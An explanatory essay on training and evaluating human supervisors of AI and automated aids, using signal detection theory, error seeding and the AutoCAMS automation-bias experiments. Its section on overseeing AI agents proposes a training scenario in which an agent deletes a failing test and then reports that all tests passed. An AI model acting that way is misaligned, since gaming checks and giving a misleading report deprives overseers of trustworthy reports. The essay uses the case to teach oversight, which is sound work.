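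*Handover, escalation and the authority to stop the system* belong together because each involves somebody else when time is short. The trainee must be able to pass on a clear account of the situation, know whom to call, and stop the system without asking permission. In another case the NTSB investigated, a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, who reported minor injuries. An agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. Practice in answering routine prompts would not prepare anyone to summon help in another state or judge when the car may move. This incident supports teaching these skills, as does Article 26 of the AI Act, which expressly requires supervisors to have authority.

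*Ethical decisions* can arise even when the software performs well on average. The Austin school district asked Waymo to halt its cars while school buses were running, and a district spokesperson told CBS News that the company had refused. Waymo argued that no incident had involved a collision and that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Even if that is true, the remaining risk falls on children who had no say in it.

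Management made that decision, but a supervisor who sees three violations in one morning faces a similar one on a smaller scale. She must be able to recognise who bears the risk, give reasons for her choice and raise the matter with someone more senior. Gaube and colleagues include judgements about justice and fairness in oversight, and under the AI Act, oversight must aim to protect fundamental rights as well as safety. The case for teaching these skills therefore rests on expert opinion and law, which do not establish whether the teaching improves decisions.

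### A worked curriculum

The table applies the method to a remote assistance agent responsible for several driverless vehicles. The rows on failure modes, verification, handover and ethics adapt the incidents above, and the other three rows are invented.

| Area | Decision | Cue | Likely error | Exercise | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits and failure modes | Should cars keep entering this district? | Reports of a power failure; two cars stuck at dark traffic lights | Treating each stuck car as a separate fault | A simulated power failure with requests from many cars at once | In a new scenario, predict which cars will get stuck next |
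| Monitoring without an alarm | Does a car that has sent no request need attention? | It has stood still through two green lights | Waiting for a request | An hour of mostly uneventful fleet footage with a few unreported problems | Share of problems found in new footage, and number of false reports |
| Verification | Is the school bus signalling? | Red lights and extended stop arms | Judging from a glance or from passing traffic | Clips in which other cars pass buses with and without active signals | New clips; count missed signals and needless stops separately |
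| Intervention and fallback | Should a stopped car move, and by which command? | A blocked lane, free space ahead, people nearby | Choosing a command that is unsafe or unavailable | Practice of rarely used commands in a simulator | An unannounced repeat some months later |
| Overload and fatigue | Can I take another request? | Each request takes longer to finish | Carrying on because reactions are still quick | A rising stream of requests, with relief available | Did the trainee ask for relief before errors increased? |
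| Handover, escalation and stopping | Whom do I call, and must the car stay put? | A collision and a person on the ground | Moving the car first, or leaving the next agent uninformed | A simulated collision ten minutes before the end of a shift | Emergency call made, car held, and next agent able to state what remains to be done |
| Ethical decisions | Should cars keep using a school street after repeated violations? | Children boarding; several violations but no collision | Taking the lack of a collision as proof of acceptable risk | Conflicting requests from a school and a dispatcher | Identify who bears the risk, justify a choice and escalate; two assessors mark separately |

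The verification test counts both missed signals and false alarms, because an agent who answered "Yes" to every prompt would never miss a signalling bus but would needlessly leave cars stopped across the city. The power-failure exercise assumes that stuck cars send requests and that the requests pile up. This is partly guesswork, since Lung and Carlson do not mention remote staff.

An employer would have to set the pass marks, and could start from how well good supervisors perform on the same material.

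### Clinicians and people who oversee AI agents

AESIA wants supervisors to be properly trained in the process that the AI supports, because they make the final decision. A clinician such as a radiologist already has most of this training from her medical education, so her course can concentrate on which kinds of scan the software reads badly and what its probability scores do and do not mean. She verifies the software's output by searching the whole scan, including the parts that the software left unmarked. Her fallback is to read scans without the software, and she will keep that skill only if the hospital gives her some cases to read unaided.

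The ethical content of the training changes too. A radiologist is unlikely to discover from her own cases that the software performs worse for one group of patients, just as she is unlikely to notice drift. Gaube and colleagues make monitoring group fairness part of longer-term oversight. She can still learn to report a suspicious run of errors and to ask for performance figures by patient group.

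Published frameworks offer much less for people who oversee AI agents. Gaube and colleagues say that systems that act on their own across several steps create new oversight problems, but a course designer would have to base most of the syllabus on analogies with older jobs.

Verification probably needs the most attention, because the supervisor has to check the agent's own report that it has finished. Nobody can read every step of a long run closely, so monitoring should focus on actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and changes to access rights. Stopping an agent can leave work half done, so the supervisor needs to know which changes she can reverse. At a handover, her colleague needs to know what the agent has changed and what it still has permission to do. A good exercise would be a run in which the agent deletes a failing software test and then correctly reports that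 all the tests passed.

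## How can one tell whether training has improved judgement?

An evaluation of a course has to count both the system errors that trainees catch and the correct outputs they wrongly reject, before and after the course. Trainees can catch more errors simply by distrusting everything, like the remote agent who answers "Yes" to every school-bus prompt, so a rise in caught errors alone doesn't show that their judgement has improved.

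Researchers disagree about whether online games that teach people to spot fake news improve judgement. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five studies of two such games and found that players became readier to call any news item false, but no better at telling true from false. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion from 33 experiments on games and videos with 37,025 participants. Both teams used signal detection theory to separate people's ability to tell true from false from their readiness to call items false.

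### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two kinds of thing apart from how readily they report one of them. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using it to study how supervisors detect AI errors. It starts from two proportions:

- the *hit rate*, H, is the share of wrong outputs that the supervisor catches;
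- the *false-alarm rate*, F, is the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overrides.

In the underlying model, every output arouses some degree of suspicion. Wrong outputs arouse more on average, but the two ranges overlap, so she has to set a threshold and override whatever exceeds it. *Sensitivity*, written d', is the distance between the average suspicion that wrong outputs arouse and the average for correct ones. (In medicine, "sensitivity" usually means the hit rate alone.) The *criterion*, c, is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give methods for calculating such measures. The standard formulas are:

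d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. A d' of zero means the supervisor overrides correct outputs at the same rate as wrong ones. A positive c means she tends to let outputs through, and a negative c means she tends to override them.

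Some studies, such as *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), define a hit the other way round, as accepting correct advice. This leaves d' unchanged but reverses the sign of c. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), for example, a negative c means a tendency to accept the AI's recommendations. Anyone comparing studies has to check which definition each one uses.

Langer and colleagues also apply the method to unfair outputs. An evaluator must then choose a standard of fairness before classifying overrides as hits or false alarms.

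### A worked example

Suppose that a supervisor reviews 1,000 cases before training and 1,000 after it, and that the AI is wrong in 50 cases each time.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 50 | 20 | 35 |
| Correct outputs overridden, out of 950 | 19 | 190 |
| Hit rate H | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| False-alarm rate F | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| z(H) | −0.253 | 0.524 |
| z(F) | −2.054 | −0.842 |
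| Sensitivity d' | 1.80 | 1.37 |
| Criterion c | 1.15 | 0.16 |
| Total mistakes (misses plus wrong overrides) | 49 | 205 |

After the course, the supervisor catches 15 more errors because she has lowered her threshold for flagging an output. Her d', which measures how well she separates wrong outputs from correct ones, has fallen. Counting only catches would therefore make the course look like a success.

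The total number of mistakes is also a poor measure. Her accuracy falls from 95.1% to 79.5%, but someone who accepted every output without looking would score 95%. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a related criticism of research on decision aids, that scores for accuracy and agreement with the AI can hide a shift in the user's threshold.

The rise in false alarms is far too large to be due to chance, but the fall in d' might be. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for the change in d' runs from a rise of about 0.1 to a fall of about 1.0. It is this wide because each hit rate is estimated from only 50 errors. An evaluator would need to pool results from many trainees before concluding that a course had damaged their sensitivity.

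On a very short test, a trainee may also catch every error, say ten out of ten, which gives a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite. One correction is to add a half to the number of hits and one to the number of cases, so that ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11, or 0.95. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applies this correction to people's guesses about which teammates were AI.

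The formula for d' also assumes that suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham avoided this assumption by using ratings instead of yes-or-no answers. A course could likewise ask trainees to rate from 1 to 6 how likely each output is to be wrong. Each cut-off on that scale gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. The evaluator can plot these pairs as a curve and compare the curves with and without training.

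### What each mistake costs

A missed error and a wrong override rarely do equal harm. If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a wrong override, the supervisor's mistakes did 30 × 20 + 19 = 619 units of harm before training and 15 × 20 + 190 = 490 afterwards. Her employer is then better off, even though she may have become worse at telling good outputs from bad.

This is possible because her original threshold was much too high. When missing an error is 20 times as bad as overriding a correct output, she should override any output with more than a 1 in 21 chance of being wrong. The average output in this example has a 1 in 20 chance, so she should have overridden anything even slightly suspicious.

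She could have done better still with her original sensitivity and a lower threshold, catching the same 35 errors with only about 96 wrong overrides, at a cost of 396. If the fall in d' is real, telling her to override more often might have worked better than the course.

Whether the course is worthwhile also depends on how much worse a miss is than a wrong override. The course saves money or reduces harm only if a miss is more than 11.4 times as bad. The evaluator should fix this ratio before seeing the results, because otherwise a course provider could choose one that makes the course look good. Choosing the ratio is partly an ethical decision, because it weighs harm to patients whose cancer is missed against harm to other patients who are recalled unnecessarily.

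### What supervisors check before they decide

Hit rates don't explain why a supervisor missed something. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) treats scepticism, verification and reliance as separate outcomes, and a course could easily improve one without the others. For example, a trainee may become more sceptical of an AI agent and still not open the file it claims to have fixed.

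*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) shows how to measure directly whether people verify a decision aid's advice. Engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule, and when something broke, a decision aid named the fault. Each instrument reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, then appeared for ten seconds, so the computer logged which readings each student opened.

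The researchers worked out in advance which readings a student needed to confirm each diagnosis. The *share of necessary information checked* is the proportion of these that the student opened before ordering a repair. In the first experiment, this averaged 93.5% while the aid was working properly. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Eighteen of the 42 students followed it, including 11 who had opened every reading they needed. Of the 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

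*Time spent on contradictory information* distinguished students who caught the aid's error from those who followed it. Those who caught it slowed down over the readings that didn't fit the diagnosis, while the others spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right.

In the second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had decided and asked what the readings had been. Eleven of 88 students had followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. Six had skipped necessary readings, four had opened them all but could not report them correctly, and one knew that the evidence contradicted the aid but followed the aid anyway. Only that last student clearly showed what Jovchevski and colleagues call strong automation bias. A course that just taught people to open the right screens would do little for the four who had already opened them.

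*Time to intervene* is harder to interpret. Manzey and colleagues measured it as the time from the alarm to the correct repair order. Students whose aid also carried out the repair took 20.9 seconds, against about 28 seconds with less automated aids, although all the aids offered the same diagnoses. These students also skipped more of the checks on the most complicated faults. A faster response after training may therefore mean greater skill or less checking, and an evaluator needs the other measures to tell which it is.

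### What a trial has to randomise

The organiser should assign people to the training at random, because those who volunteer may already be more careful than their colleagues. The comparison group should spend the same amount of time on the same system, in a course that omits only the element being tested. Otherwise, any benefit might come from extra practice. In a control room where colleagues talk to one another, the organiser should randomise whole teams rather than individuals.

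Both groups then need the same test, with the same error rate and the same warnings about the aid. The cases should be new to everyone, and the errors should also be assigned to cases at random, so that they aren't all in the easiest ones.

Testing people before the course as well as after it can ruin the trial. If the pre-test contains a system error, they learn from experience that the system fails, and the error in the later test is no longer the first they have met. In the second experiment, nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail followed its wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. To measure how training affects the response to a first failure, the evaluator has to skip the pre-test and rely on randomisation to make the groups comparable.

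Manzey and colleagues also told all participants to expect five blocks of work, but ended some sessions after one block and the rest after four, so that nobody could guess when the final test was coming.

Measuring first failures takes many participants, since each one supplies a single yes or no. A trial would need two groups of about 75 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 20% to 5% in the share who follow the wrong advice, and most supervisors' workplaces can't spare 150 people.

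### Why errors must be seeded

In real work, AI errors may be too rare to measure how well a supervisor catches them. If the AI errs once in 1,000 cases and a supervisor reviews 200 cases a day, she sees one error every five working days on average. Collecting the 50 errors in the worked example would take 250 working days, about a year. If an evaluator adds one known error to her cases each day, it takes 50 working days.

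Seeding many more errors than that would make a supervisor look more vigilant than she is in ordinary work, because people miss fewer targets when there are more to find. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when 1% did. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews research on baggage screening that attributes much of this effect to people's threshold for reporting a target. When targets are rare, people report fewer real ones and also raise fewer false alarms.

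The effect also occurs among experts. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancers remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a special session, where half the cases showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work than in that session. The design is a good model for testing supervisors because the cancer-free cases let the evaluator measure false alarms too. However, it goes against AESIA's advice to keep seeded errors out of live work, so someone would have to intercept them before they affected treatment.

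Seeding can also change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. In a simulated screening task in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, adding fake targets helped participants find more real ones, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity (the ability to tell targets from non-targets) did not improve. The researchers judged that false-alarm rate too high for cancer screening. The trained supervisor in the worked example has the same rate.

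### From satisfaction to safety

Evaluators can measure the effects of a course at five levels, which get closer to what matters and also harder to measure.

| Level | Example for a course on scan-reading software | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Radiologists rate the course | People can enjoy a course and learn little |
| Knowledge | A written test on which bleeds the software tends to miss | People can know this and still not check |
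| Simulator performance | H, F and verification on new scans with seeded errors | Trainees know that it is an exercise |
| Transfer | The same measures during ordinary shifts, months later | Errors are few, and seeding needs safeguards |
| Safety outcomes | Patients harmed by bleeds that both software and radiologist missed | Harm is rare and has many causes |

Testing what people know is a weak substitute for testing how they perform. Every student in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment had passed a test on how to identify the faults, and the researchers had explicitly warned the 42 who used an aid to check its diagnoses. Eighteen of them still followed the aid when its diagnosis was wrong.

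The clearest example of a transfer test comes from computer security, where the trainees were ordinary employees, not supervisors of AI. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues ran a randomised trial at a large healthcare organisation. Over eight months, they sent more than 19,500 employees ten simulated phishing campaigns, which imitated the fraudulent e-mails that the training covers. They concluded that the training had limited value, and heise online reported the benefit under the title *Improvement of only 1.7 percent*. Counting the people who fall for a fake message measures only misses, so a full evaluation would also count the genuine messages that trained employees wrongly treat as fraud.

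Safety outcomes would show conclusively whether training has improved judgement, but few organisations are large enough to measure them. Suppose that software misses one cancer in every 1,000 women screened, and that training raises the share of those cancers that radiologists catch from 40% to 55%. A trial would need about 170 such cancers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. It would therefore have to screen about 340,000 women, more than three times as many as the Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography did.

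## Does experiencing automation failures in training make supervisors check better?

People who have seen an automated aid fail during training check it more carefully afterwards, but mainly for the kind of failure they have already seen. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on engineering students at the Berlin Institute of Technology, using versions of the space-capsule simulation from the study by Manzey and colleagues. The groups were small and were usually tested within hours of training, so the experiments are better evidence of how exposure to failures works than of how much it would help working supervisors, such as radiologists.

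### The space capsule

The simulation, AutoCAMS, was developed from a program that psychologists wrote to study how stress affects complex work. Five subsystems keep the cabin's oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within their target ranges without human help until something breaks.

Suppose that an oxygen valve sticks open. If the aid works properly, this is what happens:

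1. The aid detects the fault, turns on a red master alarm and starts a clock.
2. It displays a diagnosis and, in most versions, a list of steps for dealing with the fault.
3. The participant can check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow meters and graphs of the past few minutes.
4. The participant sends a repair order. The repair takes 60 seconds, and in most versions the participant has to keep the oxygen within range by hand until it is finished.
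5. If the order was right, the light turns green. If it was wrong, the light stays red and the participant has to keep going by hand until the right repair is complete.

Most diagnoses take two to four readings to check. The hardest ones also require the participant to change a setting and watch the effect. Meanwhile, the participant must record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon whenever it appears. Checking therefore takes time away from other work, as it does for a radiologist who also has to answer frequent phone calls.

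The aid can fail to report a fault, which can lead to an omission error, or report the wrong fault, which can lead to a commission error.

### Wrong diagnoses and missed alarms

The Berlin group first studied wrong diagnoses, in an experiment with 24 participants. During training, some participants saw the aid make wrong diagnoses, while a control group was only told that it might make mistakes. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) report in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* that the participants who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly. When no alarm was on, however, they looked at the data no more often than the control group did. They seemed to have learned to doubt the aid's diagnoses, but not to suspect that it might miss a fault.

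That second finding came from an exploratory analysis, so Bahner and colleagues tested the idea again, this time with missed alarms. They recruited 24 students and excluded one who ignored the instructions. Everyone trained with the aid for an hour and was explicitly warned to cross-check it. For about half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training. The experimenter reviewed the trainees' fault records every 20 minutes, so the trainees learned of any faults they had overlooked.

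Everyone then supervised the capsule for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Warning only | Warning and missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while no alarm was on | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18.2% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22.2% | 18.2% |
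| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The difference at the first missed alarm is very large, but it comes from very few people. The percentages match 8 of 10 and 2 of 11. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, but by a standard calculation its true size could be anywhere from about 19 to 81 percentage points.

By the second missed alarm, the gap had almost disappeared. The students who had received only a warning had now experienced a missed alarm themselves, and that apparently taught them what the warning had not. If so, people would learn the same lesson on the job, from the first patient whose bleed the software misses, and failure exposure lets them learn it in a simulator, where an overlooked fault harms nobody.

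The discouraging result is in the last row of the table. About three quarters of each group followed the wrong diagnosis, although every student had already experienced two missed alarms and those with failure exposure had experienced four. Repeatedly seeing the aid miss faults had not made them wary of its diagnoses when it did detect one.

This response is partly sensible. A smoke detector with a weak battery may miss a fire without raising false alarms, and people who can tell a system's good functions from its bad ones will rely on it more appropriately than people who trust or distrust all of it. But it means trainers can't substitute one kind of failure for another. A course for radiologists needs scans on which the software misses a bleed and scans on which it marks a harmless calcification.

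A later experiment with 45 people suggests that this pattern can last for at least a week. Each person trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process, with an aid that was either fully reliable, prone to missing faults or prone to misdiagnosing them. A week later, all of them encountered both kinds of failure. People who had trained with the aid that missed faults were very likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. Overall, wrong diagnoses led to far more errors than missed faults did.

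### Which failures should trainees practise?

An aid can also stop working altogether. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the students lost their aid for the final 40 minutes. They diagnosed faults as well as before. But students whose aid had carried out the repairs were slightly worse at keeping the oxygen in range than they had been at the start, whereas those who had carried out the repairs themselves had improved a good deal. The effect was fairly weak, and it appeared after only two hours of help. This result suggests that trainees should also practise working without the aid, particularly if it normally acts as well as advises.

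A real system can fail in more than three ways, so a course designer needs a way to group the failures. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier scheme that sorts automation errors by their visible symptoms, partly to help trainers write scenarios. It proposes a complementary classification based on a well-known division of human performance into skills (roughly, practised actions), rules (familiar if-then procedures) and knowledge (reasoning about something new).

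A trainer could reasonably choose one or two failures from each category, but this assumes that practice with one failure helps with others in the same category. The Berlin experiments show only that practice did not carry over between missed alarms and wrong diagnoses, which are very different kinds of failure. They leave open whether a radiologist who has seen the software miss a bleed at the edge of the brain will search better for one in the middle.

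The problem is harder for people who oversee AI agents. The designers of AutoCAMS knew all nine faults that could occur and could list the readings needed to check each one. Nobody has such a list for an agent that writes software, answers mail and moves files. If exposure protects mainly against familiar failures, the supervisor of an agent will keep meeting kinds of failure she has not practised.

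### How long does one failure protect people?

The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues tested whether a single failure has a lasting effect. Its 88 students formed four groups of 22. For two of the groups, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before another wrong one at the end. The table shows how many students followed that final diagnosis.

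| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (half an hour) | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 (two hours) | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both combined | 9 of 44 | 2 of 44 |

The combined figures favour failure exposure, but not overwhelmingly. An exact test suggests that chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty. More importantly, nearly all of the gap comes from the half-hour sessions. After two hours of correct diagnoses, three students who hadn't seen the aid fail before followed a wrong one, compared with two who had. These numbers are too small to show that the protection wears off, but they provide hardly any evidence that it lasts that long.

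In the two-hour sessions, students who had experienced an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to check the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the others. The difference lasted through all four half-hour blocks, and the students who checked more did not take measurably longer to decide. This is fairly good evidence that one failure keeps people checking the data for two hours, but the evidence that it keeps them from following bad advice is much weaker.

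The researchers had also expected students to be more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis after a longer run of correct ones, but they weren't. Among students who had seen no earlier failure, fewer followed the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after 5, though the difference may well be due to chance.

However, people do check less as they gain experience. In the first experiment, students gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, while still opening nearly all of the essential ones. They had mostly become more efficient, though an instructor who noticed only that they were checking less might have called them complacent. Even so, 18 of the 42 students followed their aid's first wrong diagnosis. The number was similar whether the aid only diagnosed faults (6 of 14), also recommended what to do (7 of 14) or carried out the repair as well (5 of 14).

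Across the Berlin experiments, the share of students who followed the first wrong diagnosis ranged from about a fifth to three quarters. The simulation was much the same each time, so the share must depend on details that nobody has identified.

One possible explanation is how well people can do the job unaided. *Misuse of automation*, a shorter report by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey on the experiment with 88 students, mentions that participants first had to pass a 45-minute practical test of finding and managing faults by hand. Error rates in that experiment were low. In the experiment where 18 of 42 went wrong, the students only had to pass a questionnaire. Being able to do the task by hand may protect people before they have seen any failure, though the researchers did not set out to test this.

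### Three routes to the same error

A supervisor who follows bad advice may not have checked it, may have looked at the evidence without taking it in, or may have understood the evidence and discounted it. The supervisor needs different help in each case, even though the screen and the damage look the same.

In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, six of the eleven students who followed the final diagnosis took the first route, four took the second, and one took the third.

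Three of the four students who looked without taking in what they saw said the nitrogen flow had been normal. That is what the aid's diagnosis implied, but they had opened the reading that showed the flow was much too low. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall everything they had checked.

The researchers compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. Alternatively, the students may have read the flow correctly, accepted the diagnosis for some other reason and then reconstructed the reading from the diagnosis when questioned. The immediate questioning makes this less likely, as does the finding in the first experiment that the students who followed the wrong advice did not slow down over the contradictory readings. However, the distinction is based on only four people.

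Something similar may have happened to the Nottingham mammography readers, whose eye movements hardly changed with AI although they missed many more cancers. Alternatively, they might have seen the cancers but become more reluctant to report them. Eye movements alone are not enough to tell which happened.

Incomplete checking accounted for 7 of the 18 errors in the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, but for about 80% of the commission errors in the study by Bahner and colleagues. In the latter study, students who caught the aid's wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the useful readings for earlier faults, while those who followed it had opened only 49%. How a supervisor checks the aid while it is right may therefore give an instructor some warning of what she will do when it is wrong.

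Experiencing a failure affects the first route, because people who have seen one open more of the data. Its effect on the second is unknown, since the published results don't break down the three routes by whether students had experienced an earlier failure. An exercise aimed at inattentive looking might ask trainees, before they open a reading, to state what it should be if the diagnosis is right, so that a mismatch would be harder to overlook. This is a guess, but the exercise addresses a problem that a rule such as "always open the flow meter" would not.

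Discounting is harder to correct through training, and the experiment offers little guidance because the one student who did it couldn't clearly explain why. A supervisor at work might do the same because she assumes the machine has information she lacks, or because overruling it would get her in trouble with her boss. She would need practice in overruling the system and an employer who supports her when she does.

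### How trust falls and recovers

Reichenbach and colleagues explain the effect of experience with two feedback loops. When the aid is right, people trust it more and put less effort into checking. If nothing bad follows, saving that effort encourages them to check even less the next time. When the aid is visibly wrong, people trust it less and go back to checking the data.

The students' ratings of their trust, on a ten-point scale, fitted this account. Among students who experienced no early failure, trust rose over the first three blocks, then fell sharply after the wrong diagnosis at the end, to slightly below its starting level. Among those who experienced a failure at the start, trust fell immediately and was still low after five correct diagnoses. It took about 20 correct diagnoses for trust to recover after a single wrong one. A second failure lowered trust again, but by less than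 the first.

As the students' trust ratings recovered, they kept opening nearly all the necessary readings. This suggests that a habit of checking can outlast the suspicion that started it, at least for two hours. It also means that a questionnaire about trust is a poor way to find out whether a course has worked. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a more recent study of automation use, likewise found only a modest correlation between how much people said they trusted an aid and how often they followed it. In the experiment with a week's delay, differences in trust between the training groups disappeared during the test.

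Both loops depend on the person finding out what happened. In AutoCAMS, a wrong repair leaves a red light on. A radiologist who passes a scan on which the software missed a bleed may not hear about it for days, if at all. Until she does, the case looks like another success for the software, so it makes her less careful when it should have made her more careful. Over years of real work, she could encounter many failures but learn of very few. A simulator can show her the error within seconds, which may be its main advantage over experience on the job.

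### Why frequent failures can reduce checking

*Adapting to Imperfect Automation* (Schuler and Yang) found that working with an aid that often failed did not make people very careful supervisors. In the study, 41 students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target while watching for people in photographs from a simulated drone. An aid announced "danger" or "safe", and it was wrong in 20 of 100 rounds. The students could see only one task at a time, so they had to leave the circle to check the photographs. They learned their score after every round.

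They checked less and less over the 100 rounds. The share of alarms they followed without looking at the photographs rose from 29% in the first quarter to 54% in the last, and the share of all-clear messages they accepted without looking rose from 44% to 65%.

Giving up checking improved the students' overall results, though it looks like complacency. Their scores on the joystick task rose by almost 30%, and their scores for detecting threats hardly changed. They lost at most five points for missing a threat, and the aid was right often enough that they gained little by looking for themselves. If they had lost a hundred points for a missed threat, giving up checking would have been a terrible strategy, and they might not have adopted it.

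Trainees therefore learn from exercises how much checking is worth, as well as how to do it. If an exercise scores speed and penalizes errors lightly, they will learn to stop checking. By contrast, the AutoCAMS students had firm instructions to check, their aid rarely failed, and a wrong repair meant more work by hand.

The averages also hide large differences between students. All 41 used an aid of the same quality, but by the last quarter about 15 of them followed more than nine in ten alarms without looking, and about 15 others did so for fewer than one in ten. An instructor who looked only at the class average would conclude that her students relied on the aid moderately, when few of them did.

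### The risk of too much distrust

Exposing trainees to automation failures can go too far. In the first AutoCAMS experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students with an aid chose the right repair on the first try in almost all cases while the aid was reliable, compared with about 91% for students working alone. A course that persuaded them to disregard the aid would have made them worse at the job.

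*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reviews research in which people often underestimated how reliable an imperfect aid was. One explanation is that they expect machines to be flawless and so give too much weight to an error. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a study in which people who believed that automation either works perfectly or doesn't work at all lost noticeably more trust after an error, while people who merely had high expectations of it did not. A trainee with this all-or-nothing belief could become unwilling to use the system after a single staged failure.

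Telling people how well they performed may not be enough to bring their trust into line with an aid's reliability. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, people received immediate feedback on their performance with an aid whose reliability changed during the session. Their trust fell in both groups and did not track the changes in reliability. The study did not test training, however.

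The failure rate in an exercise therefore matters. Schuler and Yang recount an experiment from 1993 in which just under 10% of participants adopted an all-or-nothing strategy, ignoring an alarm that was right 25% of the time and always obeying one that was right 75% of the time. Course designers have good reason to make failures frequent, because a trainee will learn nothing in an afternoon if the software fails in only one case in a thousand. But if she sees it fail in every third exercise, she may conclude that it is useless. The instructor should tell her the true failure rate and include enough correct outputs for her to practise accepting them.

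The AutoCAMS experiments are of limited help in judging this risk. Students who experienced an early failure took no longer over their decisions, which suggests that doubt hadn't made them indecisive. However, Manzey and colleagues did not compare how often students with and without failure exposure rejected correct diagnoses. In signal detection terms, they measured the hit rate but not the false-alarm rate, and they based the hit rate on a single wrong diagnosis per person. The fall from nine commission errors to two could therefore reflect better judgement, a lower threshold for overriding the aid, or both. The extra checking favours better judgement, since students who merely distrusted the aid would have had less reason to look up the readings.

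### Can training prevent automation bias?

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Later experiments support this if "prevent" is read strictly, since nothing in them came close to eliminating the bias. Two of the 44 students who had already seen the aid fail still followed its next wrong diagnosis, and some people made errors even after opening every reading they should have.

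Still, if the combined result of the second experiment is roughly right, one staged failure cut the share of people who followed wrong advice from about 20% to about 5%, and it took only a few minutes. Hospitals adopt measures with much smaller benefits. Manzey, who co-wrote the review, seems to see no conflict between the two findings. Two years after it, he and his colleagues recommended that operator training take practical experience of failures into account, citing the review among their sources.

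The review also groups training with instructions, while the experiments on failure exposure separate them. Everyone in the study of missed alarms was told to cross-check, yet 80% of those given only this instruction overlooked the first fault that the aid missed. The review's pessimism is therefore much better justified for instructions than for training in which people experience failures. The review is right to treat the problem as one of attention, and experiencing a failure may redirect attention in a way that an instruction does not.

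### From engineering students to supervisors

The participants in the Berlin experiments were engineering students, about 24 years old on average, who earned €40 or €70. Manzey and colleagues consider them fairly similar to the people who operate such plants. The students had learned a complicated system well enough to diagnose its faults, but they did not have years of experience with it. The knowledge gained from experience might help a professional spot a wrong diagnosis, but she has also worked thousands of uneventful hours, which might outweigh the effect of one staged failure. The experiments cannot show which matters more.

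The other large gap is the timescale. Complacency at work develops over months and years, as the researchers acknowledge, and they had to compress it into a couple of hours. Their students first used the aid and were misled by it on the same day. Even the week's delay in one experiment is short compared with the time between failures of a good diagnostic program. A supervisor might well forget a simulated failure before she encounters a real one. That is a reason to repeat the exercise, but these experiments don't show how often.

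Testing the method on professionals need not be expensive. The practice set in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues contained no wrong suggestions. Researchers could repeat the experiment but include two or three wrong suggestions in the practice set for half of the radiologists, and show them the right answers immediately afterwards. Some of these suggestions should be too high and others too low, since practice with one kind of error may not protect against the other. Each radiologist would then grade a dozen mammograms with wrong suggestions and many more with correct ones, so the results would also show whether she had become better at telling them apart or had just started ignoring the suggestions.

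## Does teaching people about AI and its errors help them catch those errors?

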